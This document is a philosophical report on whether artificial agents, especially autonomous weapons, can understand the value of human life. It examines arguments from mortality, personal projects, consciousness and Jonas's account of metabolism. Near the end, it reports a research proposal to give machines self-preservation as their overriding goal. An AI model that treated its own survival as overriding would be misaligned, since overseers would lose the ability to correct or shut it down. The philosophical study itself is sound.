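# Whether artificial agents can understand the value of human life: mortality, personal projects and moral agency

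## What the question is and where it came from

Philosophers disagree about whether an artificial agent, meaning a machine or program that selects its own actions in pursuit of a goal, could understand the value of a human life. Some think this understanding depends on knowing that one will die and on giving years to projects that become part of who one is, as people do and machines do not. Others think it depends on feeling, on being alive, or only on the ability to reason. The question belongs to moral philosophy and the philosophy of mind, but it took its present form in the debate on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human decision.

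Surrender in war illustrates the question. The law of armed conflict forbids attacking a soldier who is giving himself up. Suppose a man climbs out of a trench with his hands raised, and an infantryman sees him and holds fire. Another man does the same in front of an armed ground robot that nobody is controlling. Its software matches his raised arms and lack of a rifle to a stored description of surrender, so the robot does not fire either, and both men live.

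Part of this scene has already happened. *‘Robots don’t bleed’* (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, 2026) describes an operation in the summer of 2025 in which two Russian soldiers surrendered to Ukrainian land robots and drones, with no infantry present. But a pilot miles from the front line controlled the machines, so a human being could still decide to spare the two men, whereas the imagined case has no pilot.

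Unlike the robot, the infantryman may see that the man in front of him has one life and is afraid of losing it, and that somebody expects him home. He may also see that this obliges him to spare the man, even if he hated him and no officer would ever find out. Or he may see none of this and hold fire because he fears a court martial. From the outside, the robot, the decent soldier and the frightened soldier look alike.

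### Four questions

Discussions of machines and morality often run together four questions, about behaviour, knowledge, understanding and agency.

The question about behaviour is whether a machine can act as morality requires, which engineers can test at least in part. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations' Special Rapporteur on unlawful killings, doubted in his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013) that robots could easily establish whether someone was wounded or surrendering. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), a defence of autonomous weapons, reports the same objection from their critics. But Heyns also gave the case for using robots. A soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is a fighter or a civilian may shoot at once out of an instinct for survival, whereas a robot could move closer and fire only when fired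 upon.

Even if a machine behaved well, the other questions would remain open. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* (2020), grant for the sake of argument that a future weapon could recognise surrender, keep to the laws of war and act just as a morally responsible agent would. They point out that a soldier may mistake a camera for a gun, react too late, or get the facts right but weigh them badly. Only the last is a mistake of moral judgement. A machine that made far fewer mistakes of fact and execution could therefore have a better record than human soldiers without making any moral judgements.

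The next question is whether a machine can know moral truths, for example that killing a prisoner is wrong. A person can learn from a trustworthy adviser that an act is wrong, and so know it without being able to say why. A machine would presumably need beliefs in order to know anything. Skerker and colleagues think that beliefs and desires probably require some form of conscious experience. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, replies that none of the leading accounts of belief requires it, whether they treat a belief as an internal representation, a pattern of behaviour or a state with a certain causal role.

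Moral understanding is the grasp of why something is right or wrong. Semler tests for it using six abilities listed by the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation of it and explain it in their own words. They can also draw the conclusion when given the reason, supply the reason when given the conclusion, and do both in a similar but not identical case. Applied to the surrender, the test would be whether an agent that spares a man with raised hands would also spare one who lies unconscious with his hands at his sides, and whether it could say what the two have in common. A person who merely follows a moral rulebook can pick out moral reasons, give each its listed weight and act accordingly without moral understanding, and so might fail the test.

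All six are abilities to reason. One of the main disputes is whether moral understanding consists only of these abilities or also includes some felt sense of how serious it is to kill.

In this report, a moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. Semler notes that philosophers have used the term for several things, among them having moral obligations, being open to praise and blame, and being competent in moral matters, and that a being can have some of these without the others. Toddlers act, but they are not moral agents, because they lack moral concepts. Heyns warned that the word "autonomous", applied to a robot, does not mean anything like moral agency. Skerker and colleagues use the related idea of a duty-bearer, a being that can have moral duties and therefore also moral permissions, such as a soldier's permission to fire on the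 enemy. Their example of someone who falls short is a small boy who refrains from hitting his brother only because he fears the consequences. Adults might praise him for obedience, but not for moral maturity.

### The authority of a moral reason

In chess, a bishop may move only diagonally. This rule gives players a reason to move it that way for as long as they want to play chess. Someone who is tired of the game can push the bishop straight up the board, or agree with a friend on different rules, without doing anything wrong. The move is still illegal in chess, but that gives someone who has stopped playing no reason to avoid it.

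An agent cannot escape "Do not kill" in this way. A soldier who has lost all interest in being good, or who badly wants the surrendering man dead, still has the same reason to spare him. A moral reason has authority in the sense that it applies to an agent whatever the agent wants.

Skerker and colleagues doubt that a machine could recognise this authority. Engineers can program a weapon with moral rules, they write, but the weapon cannot distinguish those rules in kind from the rules of a game, of small boat navigation, or of matching shirts and ties. For example, a chess program can avoid moving a bishop off its diagonal by removing such moves from its list of options before it selects one. Weapon software could likewise remove "fire" from its list whenever a camera image matched the description of surrender. Both prohibitions do the same job in their programs, and a programmer could delete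 either one just as easily.

This describes one way of building a machine and does not prove that no machine could do better. Semler agrees that a being with moral concepts must be able to tell moral norms from conventional ones, but denies that this takes consciousness. In Semler's view, the being must treat certain facts as counting for or against an act. In Semler's example, a man can take a short way home that would injure a bystander or a longer way that would injure nobody. Noticing the bystander is different from treating the injury as a reason against the short way. A program might do both, and might also correctly classify "do not kill" as a moral rule and "bishops move diagonally" as a conventional one every time. It is harder to say whether it would thereby recognise the moral rule's authority or only know which rules people treat as having such authority.

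### Two senses of the value of a life

"The value of a human life" can mean what a life is worth to the person living it. That person may want to see his daughter grow up, finish building his house, or simply not die. Skerker and colleagues describe this with a phrase from the political philosopher Robert Nozick: "His is the only life he has." This value varies from person to person, and for someone in deep despair it may shrink to almost nothing.

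The same words can also mean the worth that others must respect, whatever the person himself feels. If the man in despair walks out of the trench with his hands up, he has the same claim to be spared as the man who longs to go home, and a soldier who shot either would commit the same crime. Human rights lawyers usually use the words in this sense. Heyns, in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), writes of the unique value of each individual life and argues that even an enemy whom soldiers may lawfully kill keeps a right to dignity.

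An agent could understand what a life is worth to its owner without understanding the worth that others must respect, or the reverse. A torturer may know exactly how much his victim's life means to the victim and see no obligation to respect it. An official may sincerely accept that every life has an equal claim to protection but have little sense of what any of those lives is like for the person living it. Anyone who claims that machines cannot understand the value of life therefore needs to say which value they mean. If they mean the worth that others must respect, they also need to explain why an agent could understand it only by knowing what a life is worth to its owner.

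### Consciousness and sentience

Many skeptics doubt that a machine could grasp the value of a life because they doubt that it could feel anything. Two terms recur in their arguments. A creature has phenomenal consciousness if it has experiences, so that there is something it is like to be that creature. Sentience, in the narrower sense used in this report, is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pain. Seeing a square is an experience, but it need not feel good or bad. Semler points out that some authors use the two terms interchangeably. Both differ from access consciousness, which means only that information is available for use in memory and reasoning.

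Philosophers separate experience from function by imagining a "zombie", a being that works exactly like a human but has no experience. If it touches a hot stove, it screams and pulls back its hand but feels no pain. The state that makes it scream is a functional equivalent of pain, meaning a state that plays the same causal role as pain whether or not the being feels anything.

In the infantryman's place, such a being would hold fire, explain its reasons well, and perhaps talk soberly that evening about the man it had nearly shot. Anyone who takes understanding to be a matter of function has to credit it with understanding, while anyone who ties understanding to feeling has to say that it lacks the essential thing. Observing its behaviour could not settle the disagreement, because the being is defined as behaving just as a human would.

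### "Morality and mortality"

People were debating autonomous weapons before anyone made mortality central to the debate. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody could justly be held responsible for the deaths such weapons caused, and in 2012 Human Rights Watch published a case against them. Heyns took up the legal and practical worries in his report of April 2013 and called on states to adopt national moratoria. He presented the report to the Human Rights Council on 30 May. According to *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*, a note by the disarmament group Article 36, this was the first time that states had discussed fully autonomous weapons in an international forum.

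In one passage of the UN report, Heyns set the practical worries aside and supposed that the robots could comply with the law and would on average save lives. He wrote that it might still be inherently wrong to let them decide whom to kill, and that if so, no level of technical competence could justify their use. This argument rested on the belief that a human being must make the decision to kill and take responsibility for each life lost. He added that machines "lack morality and mortality" and for that reason should not have powers of life and death over human beings, a remark that later writers could build on.

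He did not explain what mortality adds to morality. The remark may be about risk, since something that cannot die risks nothing by fighting. In the same report, Heyns questioned whether it can still be called war when one side faces no existential risk, and his 2017 article tentatively suggested that people may endanger others only while they endanger themselves. But that objection would also apply to the Ukrainian pilot, who sat miles from the front line. The remark may instead mean that a being that cannot die cannot know what it takes from the person it kills. This reading does distinguish the pilot from the machine, because the pilot will die one day and knows it.

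By 2017 Heyns had repeated the remark and added that machines have "no understanding of the importance of life". He conceded that some human beings also lack this understanding, but claimed that machines by their nature can never have it. He gave no argument for this claim, and the positions that follow can all be read as attempts to defend it, refute it or show that it does not matter.

Skerker and colleagues hold that artificial agents cannot understand the value of human life because they have no sense of their own mortality and no experience of personal projects, the long-term commitments by which people partly define themselves. A broader view is that only a living thing, which must keep itself going or die, can value anything. Other philosophers emphasize feeling or a shared human life. Semler reports that Carissa Véliz calls algorithms "moral zombies" because they lack sentience, and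 that Wendell Wallach and Shannon Vallor require an embodied grasp of "the fabric of moral life". Semler disagrees that feeling is necessary, and argues that a being with no experience at all could reach moral understanding through reasoning and be a moral agent. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders defend a looser kind of moral agency that requires no mental states, and so no understanding.

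## The argument from mortality and personal projects

Skerker and colleagues try to explain why many people are more disturbed by a robot that kills than by a soldier who does. They start from the idea that combatants tacitly agree to let enemy combatants, and nobody else, attack them. Only a duty-bearer can receive this permission, so the explanation works only if a machine cannot bear duties.

They could have argued only that nobody grants permissions to a toaster or a power lathe, and that a weapon is a machine too. They went further for two reasons. First, a defender of autonomous weapons could object that a future machine may be much more like a person than like a toaster. Second, the missing permission explains too little of the horror. A terrorist who poses as a civilian also has no permission to kill soldiers, but the prospect of being killed by him seems to arouse a different emotion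 from the prospect of being killed by a robot. They therefore looked for something that the robot fails to understand about the people it kills.

### The steps of the argument

The authors do not number their premises, but their reasoning comes to this:

1. A duty-bearer must be able to weigh moral reasons as moral reasons, and not merely obey rules that happen to be moral ones.
2. To weigh moral reasons in this way, an agent must appreciate the value of human life.
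3. To appreciate the value of human life, an agent must appreciate how much another person's life matters to that person.
4. An agent can appreciate this only if it first feels the significance of its own life.
5. That feeling comes from a sense of one's own mortality and from the weight of one's own projects and commitments.
6. An artificial agent has no sense of its own mortality and no projects whose weight it can feel, and it never will.
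7. An artificial agent therefore cannot understand the value of human life, and cannot be a duty-bearer.

Premises 1 and 2 rest on the paper's ten conditions for having any duties. The first five make up the capacity for moral responsibility, and very young children and people under hypnosis typically lack some of these. The other five make up moral maturity.

| | A duty-bearer must | What the authors do with the condition |
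|---|---|---|
| 1 | act voluntarily and intentionally | Grant machines a functional equivalent |
| 2 | be physically free to act or refrain | Grant a functional equivalent |
| 3 | understand roughly how its actions affect people and things | Grant a functional equivalent |
| 4 | form a particular intention and carry it out | Grant a functional equivalent |
| 5 | form intentions in response to reasons, moral or not | Grant a functional equivalent, but deny that machines respond to moral reasons as such |
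| 6 | largely control its impulses | Set it aside |
| 7 | have morally significant interests | Rely on it |
| 8 | appreciate the rights and duties that bear on its own and others' interests | Rely on it |
| 9 | judge when duty requires it to hold back | Rely on it |
| 10 | weigh whether to use its rights when this will affect others | Set it aside, then rely on it |

A landlord illustrates conditions 9 and 10. She understands that she may not build an extension on someone else's building, and she accepts this duty because she expects other owners to respect her property too. She has the right to evict a tenant who has stopped paying rent, but may decide to wait because he has fallen seriously ill.

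The authors drop condition 6 because robots have no impulses of the relevant kind. They drop condition 10 because asking whether a weapon would forgo its right to kill presupposes that it has one, which is the question at issue. Yet when they explain why even a sophisticated weapon falls short, they include condition 10 again among the relevant capacities. Their account of condition 5 also changes. In the list, responding to a reason of any kind is enough, so a navigation program that changes course because of ice might qualify. Shortly afterwards, they describe it as the ability to respond to moral reasons, which is a much stricter requirement and the one the rest of the argument needs.

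None of the ten conditions mentions death or projects. The argument uses them only to explain why a machine could not appreciate rights and duties or treat moral reasons as moral. Condition 7 might have excluded machines by itself, since anything without morally significant interests fails it, however much it understands. But having no interests is different from being ignorant of other people's, so failing condition 7 would not by itself show that machines cannot understand the value of life.

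### From one's own life to other lives

Skerker and colleagues start from Nozick's phrase about the only life a man has. They argue that to understand what it means to someone that he has only one life, an agent must have felt what its own life means to it. They then describe how people come to feel this.

Children know that people die. The authors distinguish this knowledge from the later feeling that one will die too, which comes after a person has lost grandparents, and perhaps a schoolmate in a car crash. They repeat the common remark that teenagers are reckless because they think they are invincible. Maturity brings a sense of one's limits, partly through declining physical strength, and perhaps also the imagination and empathy to put oneself in the place of the dying.

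Teenagers who feel invincible are a problem for the argument, because many soldiers are eighteen or nineteen. If such a soldier does not yet appreciate the value of life, then by this argument he is not a duty-bearer, and an enemy can no more give him permission to attack than give it to a robot. The paper avoids this result by crediting every "mentally normal adult" with the appreciation. But then the appreciation cannot require the humbling that the paper associates with age. A faint sense of mortality has to be enough, and the paper does not specify how faint it may be.

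On this account, projects get their weight from the experience of choosing them over others, the effort they take and the pain of failure. A man who has spent ten years of weekends building his own house has given up other things for it, and may have had to pull down a wall and start again. The house has become part of how he thinks of himself. He can imagine what it would be like to die before finishing it, so he has some idea of what another man would lose if he were shot dead.

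The authors think an autonomous weapon has nothing like this. It can, in a sense, hold back its own projects, for instance by giving up its programmed goal of hitting the enemy when civilians are in the way. It can also log everything it does, but it cannot look back over the log and get a sense of self from it. It "cannot fear death nor savor life", so it cannot attribute such feelings to the people it targets.

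Someone who feels all this about his own life must still come to see the value of other lives. The authors consider this fairly easy, since a moment's thought reveals that everyone else is just as complex, and one concludes that their lives are just as valuable. The step is larger than it looks, because it leads from what a life is worth to its owner to the worth that others must respect. A soldier could accept the fact that his enemy is as complex as he is and still think that only lives on his own side count. Knowing that he will die, or having a house to finish, does not oblige him to think otherwise.

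The authors' comparison with the sociopath has the same gap. They say that a machine is less able than a sociopath to appreciate the gravity of human life, because the sociopath at least values his own life but cannot extend this concern to others, whereas the machine has no such concern to extend. Yet they also deny that sociopathic killers are duty-bearers, listing them with trained dogs, children and patients suffering from violent hallucinations. So a man can fear death, have ambitions and still not be a duty-bearer. If that is right, mortality and projects are at most part of what understanding requires. The sociopath, as the authors describe him, differs from the decent infantryman in lacking concern for other people, though psychologists dispute how well real psychopaths fit this picture. Only premise 4 implies that a machine would have to care about itself before it could care about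 anyone else.

### The same number of deaths

Military norms permit an attack that will foreseeably kill civilians only if the deaths are unintended, unavoidable and outweighed by the good of the tactical victory. Suppose an officer wants to destroy a bridge that carries enemy supplies. She estimates that the strike will kill four civilians, judges that destroying the bridge outweighs their deaths, and fires. An autonomous weapon makes the same estimate, accepts the same number of deaths and hits the same bridge. Skerker and colleagues compare such cases in general terms, without this example, and conclude that the human and the machine would not be performing the same action.

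They argue that civilians can give permission to endanger them only to agents who will weigh their deaths with "an appropriate reluctance". The officer can suffer over the decision, whereas the machine only uses the four deaths as a number in a calculation. She may need a quiet moment afterwards or talk about it soberly later, and she may feel what Bernard Williams called agent-regret, the emotion of someone who has caused harm without being at fault.

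The officer and the machine bring about exactly the same result by the same calculation. If four deaths are acceptable when she fires, it is hard to see why they should be too many when the machine does. People do tell actions apart by what lies behind them, and the same banknotes handed to an official may be a fee or a bribe. But a bribe buys something that a fee does not, while the officer's and the machine's actions have the same result. One could answer that the machine had no permission to kill anyone, but that answer relies on the agreement between combatants, not on any difference in how the two reached their decision.

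The authors also concede that an experienced soldier may kill without much emotion. Suppose the officer is such a veteran and feels nothing when the bridge falls. The authors would still distinguish her action from the machine's, because they hold that what matters is the capacity to act for moral reasons, whether or not she exercises it. But then the difference lies in what she could have felt, and the example no longer includes the reluctance that made it persuasive.

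Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that the reluctant soldier is rare. He writes that very few soldiers in a firefight think about what it means to take a life, because most simply want to survive. He also quotes a drone pilot who compared remote combat to a video game. These anecdotes do not refute a claim about what humans are capable of, since the pilot might have thought harder about what he was doing. But they do suggest that the picture of a human who feels the weight of killing describes some soldiers much better than others.

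Skerker and colleagues give the example of a missile officer on a submarine who never sees the people he kills but can "intellectually grapple" with what he does. He understands that an enemy could also attack him and his fellow citizens, and that foreigners value their lives as much as he values his. This sounds more like reflection than feeling. If reflection is enough for the officer, the authors need to explain why a machine that reasoned in the same way would still lack something.

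A critic might also object that no machine could judge how many deaths a bridge is worth unless it appreciated the value of life. The authors reply to a similar objection that a machine could outperform soldiers merely by making fewer mistakes of fact and execution. But no camera can show that a bridge is worth four lives rather than forty. If human beings supplied that weighting, the machine relies on their moral judgement. If the machine found it unaided, the authors would have to explain how it weighed lives correctly without appreciating their value.

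Engineers might try to build the reluctance in. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* proposes "machine guilt", because human guilt is at least partly a way of correcting errors. Blame prompts people to revise how they represent a situation in which they chose badly, and a robot could make a similar revision. A weapon with this mechanism might become more cautious after a strike that killed too many people. That would not give it agent-regret, which people feel even when they made no mistake. If the officer was right to destroy the bridge, she has nothing to correct, but she may still lie awake thinking of the four people who died.

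### What "first" could mean

Premise 4 depends heavily on the word "first". In the paper's wording, appreciating another person's life is possible "only if I first experience the significance of my own life to me". "First" may mean earlier in time, as when a small child cares about himself and later learns that other people care about themselves too. Human beings may develop this way, but it need not be the only way to come to appreciate another person's life, just as a foreigner can learn Hungarian from a textbook although most Hungarians learned it from their parents.

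They may instead mean that the one logically requires the other, just as nobody can grasp what an uncle is without grasping what a parent is. That would rule out every alternative route. But the examples of the teenager, the dead grandparents and the failed endeavours could not establish a logical requirement, because they only illustrate how people mature. There also seem to be counterexamples. A man in deep despair, who no longer cares whether he lives, may jump into a river to save a drowning child and know perfectly well why her life is worth saving. The authors could reply that he once valued his own life and remembers what that was like, but this reply returns to the claim about time.

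A third reading fits their language better. They write that people "affectively project" onto others the value that they feel in their own existence. On this reading, we know from our own case what it is like for others to value their lives, just as anyone who has had a toothache knows what another person's toothache is like. A machine that had never valued its own existence would not know what it is like for the man in the trench to value his. This is the most plausible version of premise 4, but it gives them less than they need. A dentist who has never had a toothache can still see a patient's pain as a reason to give an anaesthetic. Likewise, a machine might know that the man wants to live and treat this as a reason to spare him, without knowing how it feels to want to live. Premise 4 was supposed to settle whether such a machine would understand the value of his life, and this reading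 leaves that question open.

### Mortality, projects or feeling

To exclude machines, the paper needs mortality and personal projects to be the only possible source of an appreciation of life's value, but it offers no argument for that. It claims only that people's valuing of their own lives is "typically" connected with an appreciation that they will die, and that mortality and projects "allow" a normal adult to appreciate the value of life. Both claims leave open the possibility that a machine could come to this appreciation another way, as a balloon flies without wings.

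It is also unclear whether an agent needs both personal projects and a sense of its own mortality to understand the value of human life. According to the introduction, artificial agents fail because they lack the experience of having personal projects "or" of sensing their own mortality. Suppose a woman who could neither age nor die had worked for sixty years on a cathedral and then watched it burn. She would have experienced choice, effort and failure, but would have no mortality to sense. If she can understand the value of a life, mortality is unnecessary and the argument rests on projects alone. If she cannot, the paper needs to explain what those sixty years did not teach her.

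The argument may depend more on consciousness than on mortality or personal projects. The authors find it incredible that an autonomous weapon system (AWS) could value its own existence, "partly because we are skeptical that an AWS could feel anything at all". Something that feels nothing cannot feel its mortality or the weight of its projects, but it also cannot feel pain, boredom or affection, so the same doubt would support an argument from any of those.

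Two imaginary machines help to separate the role of consciousness from that of mortality and projects. The first pursues a single plan for years, gives up other plans for its sake, protects itself from damage and can recount its own history, but feels nothing. The authors would say that its lack of consciousness is enough to prevent it from understanding the value of life, because they hold that functional equivalents are not enough. The second machine feels pleasure and pain, but its engineers restore it from a copy whenever it is destroyed, and it has never committed itself to anything for longer than an afternoon. If it also cannot understand the value of life, then mortality and projects matter independently of consciousness. The authors' conclusion implies that it cannot, but their main ground for premise 6, the doubt that machines feel, does not apply to it.

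Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, makes a similar diagnosis of the wider objection that autonomous weapons violate human dignity. The paper imagines a weapon that does everything it can to avoid killing, even at great risk to itself. This machine would consider the value of human life, perhaps more than an exhausted soldier does. Haiden suggests that anyone who still objects to it is really objecting that it is not conscious and cannot feel the weight of its decision, which does not yet show that the machine violates anyone's dignity.

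If the diagnosis also holds for Skerker and colleagues, mortality and projects describe what people feel about their lives, but machines are excluded because they cannot feel. The argument would then depend entirely on the claim that machines cannot be conscious, which Skerker and colleagues express as a doubt and do not defend.

### From "cannot conceive" to "cannot"

The authors are more confident in some sentences than in others. They find it "hard to imagine" how a weapon could bear duties, and "cannot conceive" of how it could have a sense of its history and mortality. Elsewhere they say that a machine "will never" experience the two things that let adults appreciate the value of life.

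The authors cannot see how a machine could know and feel that it will end, but this does not show that such a machine is impossible. A married bachelor is impossible because the description contradicts itself, and the authors identify no contradiction in the idea of such a machine. Nobody can yet explain how brain tissue produces experience, but it does. Not all philosophers share the authors' difficulty, either. *Life of the Mind Persons and Survival*, an essay on what makes someone a person, asks whether creatures that are not biologically alive could have a "life of the mind" and answers that they could. That answer does not prove that such creatures are possible, but it means the authors cannot take for granted that they are inconceivable.

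Skerker and colleagues are more cautious in another passage, where they write that even the most optimistic researchers think it will take decades to give machines the mental states needed to act for reasons, if it is possible at all. This forecast leaves room for a machine that one day succeeds. An article published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, which also argues from respect for the humanity of everyone involved in war, says only that machines "currently" cannot appreciate the intrinsic value of a human being. A claim limited to present machines is easier to defend, but a ban based on it might one day lapse. Skerker and colleagues want an objection that no technical progress could remove.

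Skerker and colleagues also extend their conclusion beyond weapons, saying in their abstract that "artificial agents, of which AWS are one example", cannot understand the value of human life. Read literally, this claim is too broad. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that human clones would arguably count as artificial agents, since somebody made them, but would still be full moral agents. A clone would grow old, fear death and perhaps build a house, so being made by someone does not in itself prevent an agent from understanding the value of human life.

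Even if "artificial agent" means only machines and programs, the paper's details all come from weapons, which follow targeting criteria and adapt to enemy tactics. A robot that had spent thirty years in one household, with a memory no engineer could copy and a body nobody could repair, would at least have a history of its own and something to lose. The paper could exclude such a robot at once by assuming that no machine can feel, but without that assumption it would need to examine the case separately.

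### Replies, and the aversion itself

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to the mortality premise. Heller cites the paper several times, including for its definition of a principled objection and as an example of the view that even a well-behaved weapon lacks moral agency, but he does not answer the premise where he discusses objections of this kind. He argues instead that a weapon decides nothing because it only carries out targeting rules that human beings gave it, and that those human beings can understand the gravity of killing. In response to Heller, *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) restates that autonomous weapons "lack a conception of the value of life", are insensitive to vulnerability and have no experiences of their own to draw on. It does not derive this claim from mortality or personal projects.

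Skerker and colleagues do not expect their account of the agreement between combatants to convince skeptics. They write that people who believe in that agreement will feel the aversion whether or not the belief is correct. They leave open whether their objection outweighs the lives that autonomous weapons might save. They disclose in a footnote that one of the three authors does not find death by robot any worse than death by terrorist.

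This modesty suits an explanation of why people recoil from killer robots better than it suits a moral objection to them. The explanation requires only that people believe robots cannot understand the value of a life. The paper also claims to have found a genuine moral objection, which requires that belief to be true.

This explanation can be tested. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, measures principled opposition to autonomous weapons by asking whether people agree that a human being must always control a machine's choice of who lives and who dies, that autonomous weapons breach basic ethical norms, and that using them is morally unacceptable. The answers identify people who object on principle rather than because they expect bad results, but they don't show which principle those people hold. Someone could agree with all three statements out of religious conviction,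 or because they want a human being to answer for every death, without having considered whether a robot knows that it will end.

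## The view that only a living thing that can die can value anything

Skerker and colleagues ask whether a machine could feel that it will die, while an older line of thought concerns whether a machine could die at all. An organism has to keep rebuilding itself or cease to exist, so food is good for it and poison is bad for it, whether or not it knows about either. On this view, a machine that persists without effort has nothing at stake, so nothing can matter to it and it cannot understand why a human life matters.

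The two arguments set different conditions. A bacterium meets the older one because it can die, although it will never know that it will. The eighteen-year-old soldier who feels invincible, a difficult case for Skerker and colleagues, also meets it, because his cells need oxygen whatever he believes. Present weapons do not meet it, but engineers might be able to build a machine that does.

### Jonas on metabolism and need

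The philosopher Hans Jonas set out the argument in "The Burden and Blessing of Mortality", a lecture he gave in Amsterdam in 1991, which later appeared in Portuguese as *O fardo e a benção da mortalidade* (2009). He bases his account of value on the fact that a mortal creature can die at any moment, which he calls the burden of mortality. He calls the certainty that it will eventually die the blessing.

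On this view, a thing must be more than breakable to value anything, since even a diamond will shatter if hit hard enough. A stone or a proton continues to exist without doing anything, but an organism must take in matter from its surroundings, use it and excrete it. Jonas takes this process, metabolism, to be the defining property of life. It replaces an organism's material so thoroughly that a biologist who found exactly the same parts in a body after a long interval would conclude that the body was dead.

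An organism has a kind of freedom from its matter, because it remains the same individual while the matter changes. But it is not free to stop exchanging matter with its surroundings. Jonas called this combination "needful freedom". In his sense, a thing has needs only if its existence is not assured and it must work continually to keep existing. An atom needs nothing, and would go on existing if the world around it were destroyed.

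Jonas then moves from need to value by treating living things' clinging to life as an affirmation that life is worth having. A being can cling only to what it could lose. He therefore suggests, in the form of a question, that mortality may be the only way value could enter an otherwise indifferent universe.

This step is open to challenge, because things could matter to a creature that cannot die. If such a creature could be burned, fire would be bad for it even though its existence was never in danger. Jonas could answer that feeling arose only in organisms, and he does say that nothing can be worthwhile except to a being that feels. But then the burn is bad because the creature can feel, and mortality explains at most how feeling first arose. That origin would not show that only mortal things can feel.

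Jonas's emphasis on feeling also makes it doubtful that a bacterium values anything. He suspects that a very faint inner life began with the first cells that maintained and reproduced themselves, but he admits that nobody can know this. He is confident only that inner life was present by the time animals could perceive and move. If he is wrong about the first cells, a bacterium has needs but doesn't value anything.

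The certainty of death matters less to this argument than its possibility. Jonas notes that sea anemones and bivalve molluscs do not age and that they die only from external causes, so a machine would not fail his test just because it did not age. He thinks the certainty of death is a blessing for human beings because it makes room for the young and because a finite memory could not hold an endless past.

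### From staying alive to having a point of view

Jonas strongly influenced enactivism, the theory that meaning arises from the activity by which living things maintain themselves. In *Projection or encounter?*, Hverven and Netland (2021) distinguish two claims that Jonas and the enactivists make. One is that an organism's parts produce and sustain each other, so that the organism is the purpose of its own activity. The other is that this purpose exists for the organism itself, which therefore has a point of view from which things matter to it.

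The claim that an organism has a point of view needs its own defence, because a candle flame also keeps going by taking in matter and goes out when the wax is gone. Yet a flame has no point of view from which a draught could be bad. The enactivist Ezequiel Di Paolo argued in 2005 that an organism must also be adaptive, meaning roughly that it responds to threats before they destroy it. A flame is not adaptive because it can do nothing about a draught, but a bacterium can swim away from a toxin, and a robot might also be adaptive.

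Critics object that Jonas reads human purposes into nature, against the evidence of science. Hverven and Netland defend him by replying that scientists leave purposes out of their explanations as a matter of method, not because they have discovered that nature has none. They concede that this does not prove that organisms have purposes. Jonas bases that claim partly on evolution, which makes it implausible that purpose appeared only with human beings, and partly on what people perceive when they meet other living creatures. Hverven and Netland also criticise him for judging whether other creatures have minds largely by how closely they resemble humans. That standard would count against a machine for being unlike us, regardless of what it had to do to stay in existence.

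Tom Froese, in *Life is Precious Because it is Precarious* (2017), uses these ideas against computationalism, the attempt to explain life and mind as computation. A thermometer reading means something to the nurse who takes it, but Froese asks what could make anything meaningful to a system itself. He answers that there must first be an individual, which separates itself from its surroundings by producing itself, as a cell makes its own membrane. He argues that this individual must constantly create the conditions of its own existence, which is unique and irreplaceable, so whatever helps or hinders the individual matters to it.

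A computation has no such existence to lose, because it is the same whether someone runs it on a laptop or works it out on paper. Froese regards a virtual agent as immortal in the sense that it is a structure of information that someone could recreate exactly. He acknowledges that enactivists still have to explain how the identity of a simple living system scales up to a human self.

The argument from copying would also imply that a person who could be copied has no needs. Suppose a scanner could record a man down to the last molecule and rebuild him after his death. He would still get hungry, and breaking a leg would still be bad for him. Being replaceable therefore does not show that a program has no needs. In practice, a robot may also keep everything it has learned on a single chip, with no copy anywhere.

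### Building a machine with something to lose

Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio treat machines' lack of a stake in their own survival as an engineering problem. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), they note that researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, without asking "whose goals?" They propose that an intelligent machine should have self-preservation as its own overriding goal. Organisms pursue this goal through homeostasis, the regulation of the body's internal state within limits compatible with life. According to *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* in Science News, the robot would have to monitor its own internal state, because it would use feelings to detect when something needed repair. Man and Damasio propose building such machines with materials from soft robotics and methods from deep learning.

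An ordinary robot would not meet Jonas's condition, because it needs battery charge to move but not to exist. If its battery runs flat, it stays intact until someone recharges it. A robot with a soft body that fell apart unless the robot kept repairing it would come closer. Jonas's distinction is not perfectly sharp, however, since clinics keep human embryos frozen for years, with their metabolism almost stopped, and then thaw them alive.

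Naoto Yoshida and Man have since simulated agents that regulate their own condition to find out when such agents help each other, first in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) and then in a second version, *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025). The simplest simulation imitates experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. At each step, an agent called the Possessor either eats or passes food to the Partner, which can do nothing for itself. Both agents have either high or low energy. High energy falls to low with a probability of 0.1 at each step, and low energy stays low until the agent gets food. If either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row, the run ends and a new one begins.

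The Possessor learns by trial and error to reduce its "drive", D, which measures how far it is from its desired state. Its reward at each step is proportional to the fall in D. With the settings that Yoshida and Man chose, D is about 0.05 when the Possessor's energy is high and about 3 when it is low. They compared four versions of the Possessor:

- One regulates only its own energy.
- One can also observe the Partner's energy, which they call cognitive empathy.
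- One cannot observe the Partner, but the Partner's drive counts as part of its own, which they call affective empathy: D = D(Possessor) + 0.5 × D(Partner).
- One has both kinds of empathy.

With this coupling, feeding a hungry Partner brings half as much reward as the Possessor gets from feeding itself when hungry.

The Possessor could help the Partner by passing it food. Yoshida and Man trained each version 20 times and measured how long both agents stayed alive, up to 2,000 steps. Without coupling, the Possessor rarely passed food, even when it could see that the Partner was hungry, and the pair did not survive longer with training. With coupling alone, the Possessor kept both alive, apparently by giving the Partner more food than it needed, because it could not see when the Partner was hungry. The version with both kinds of empathy passed food more selectively.

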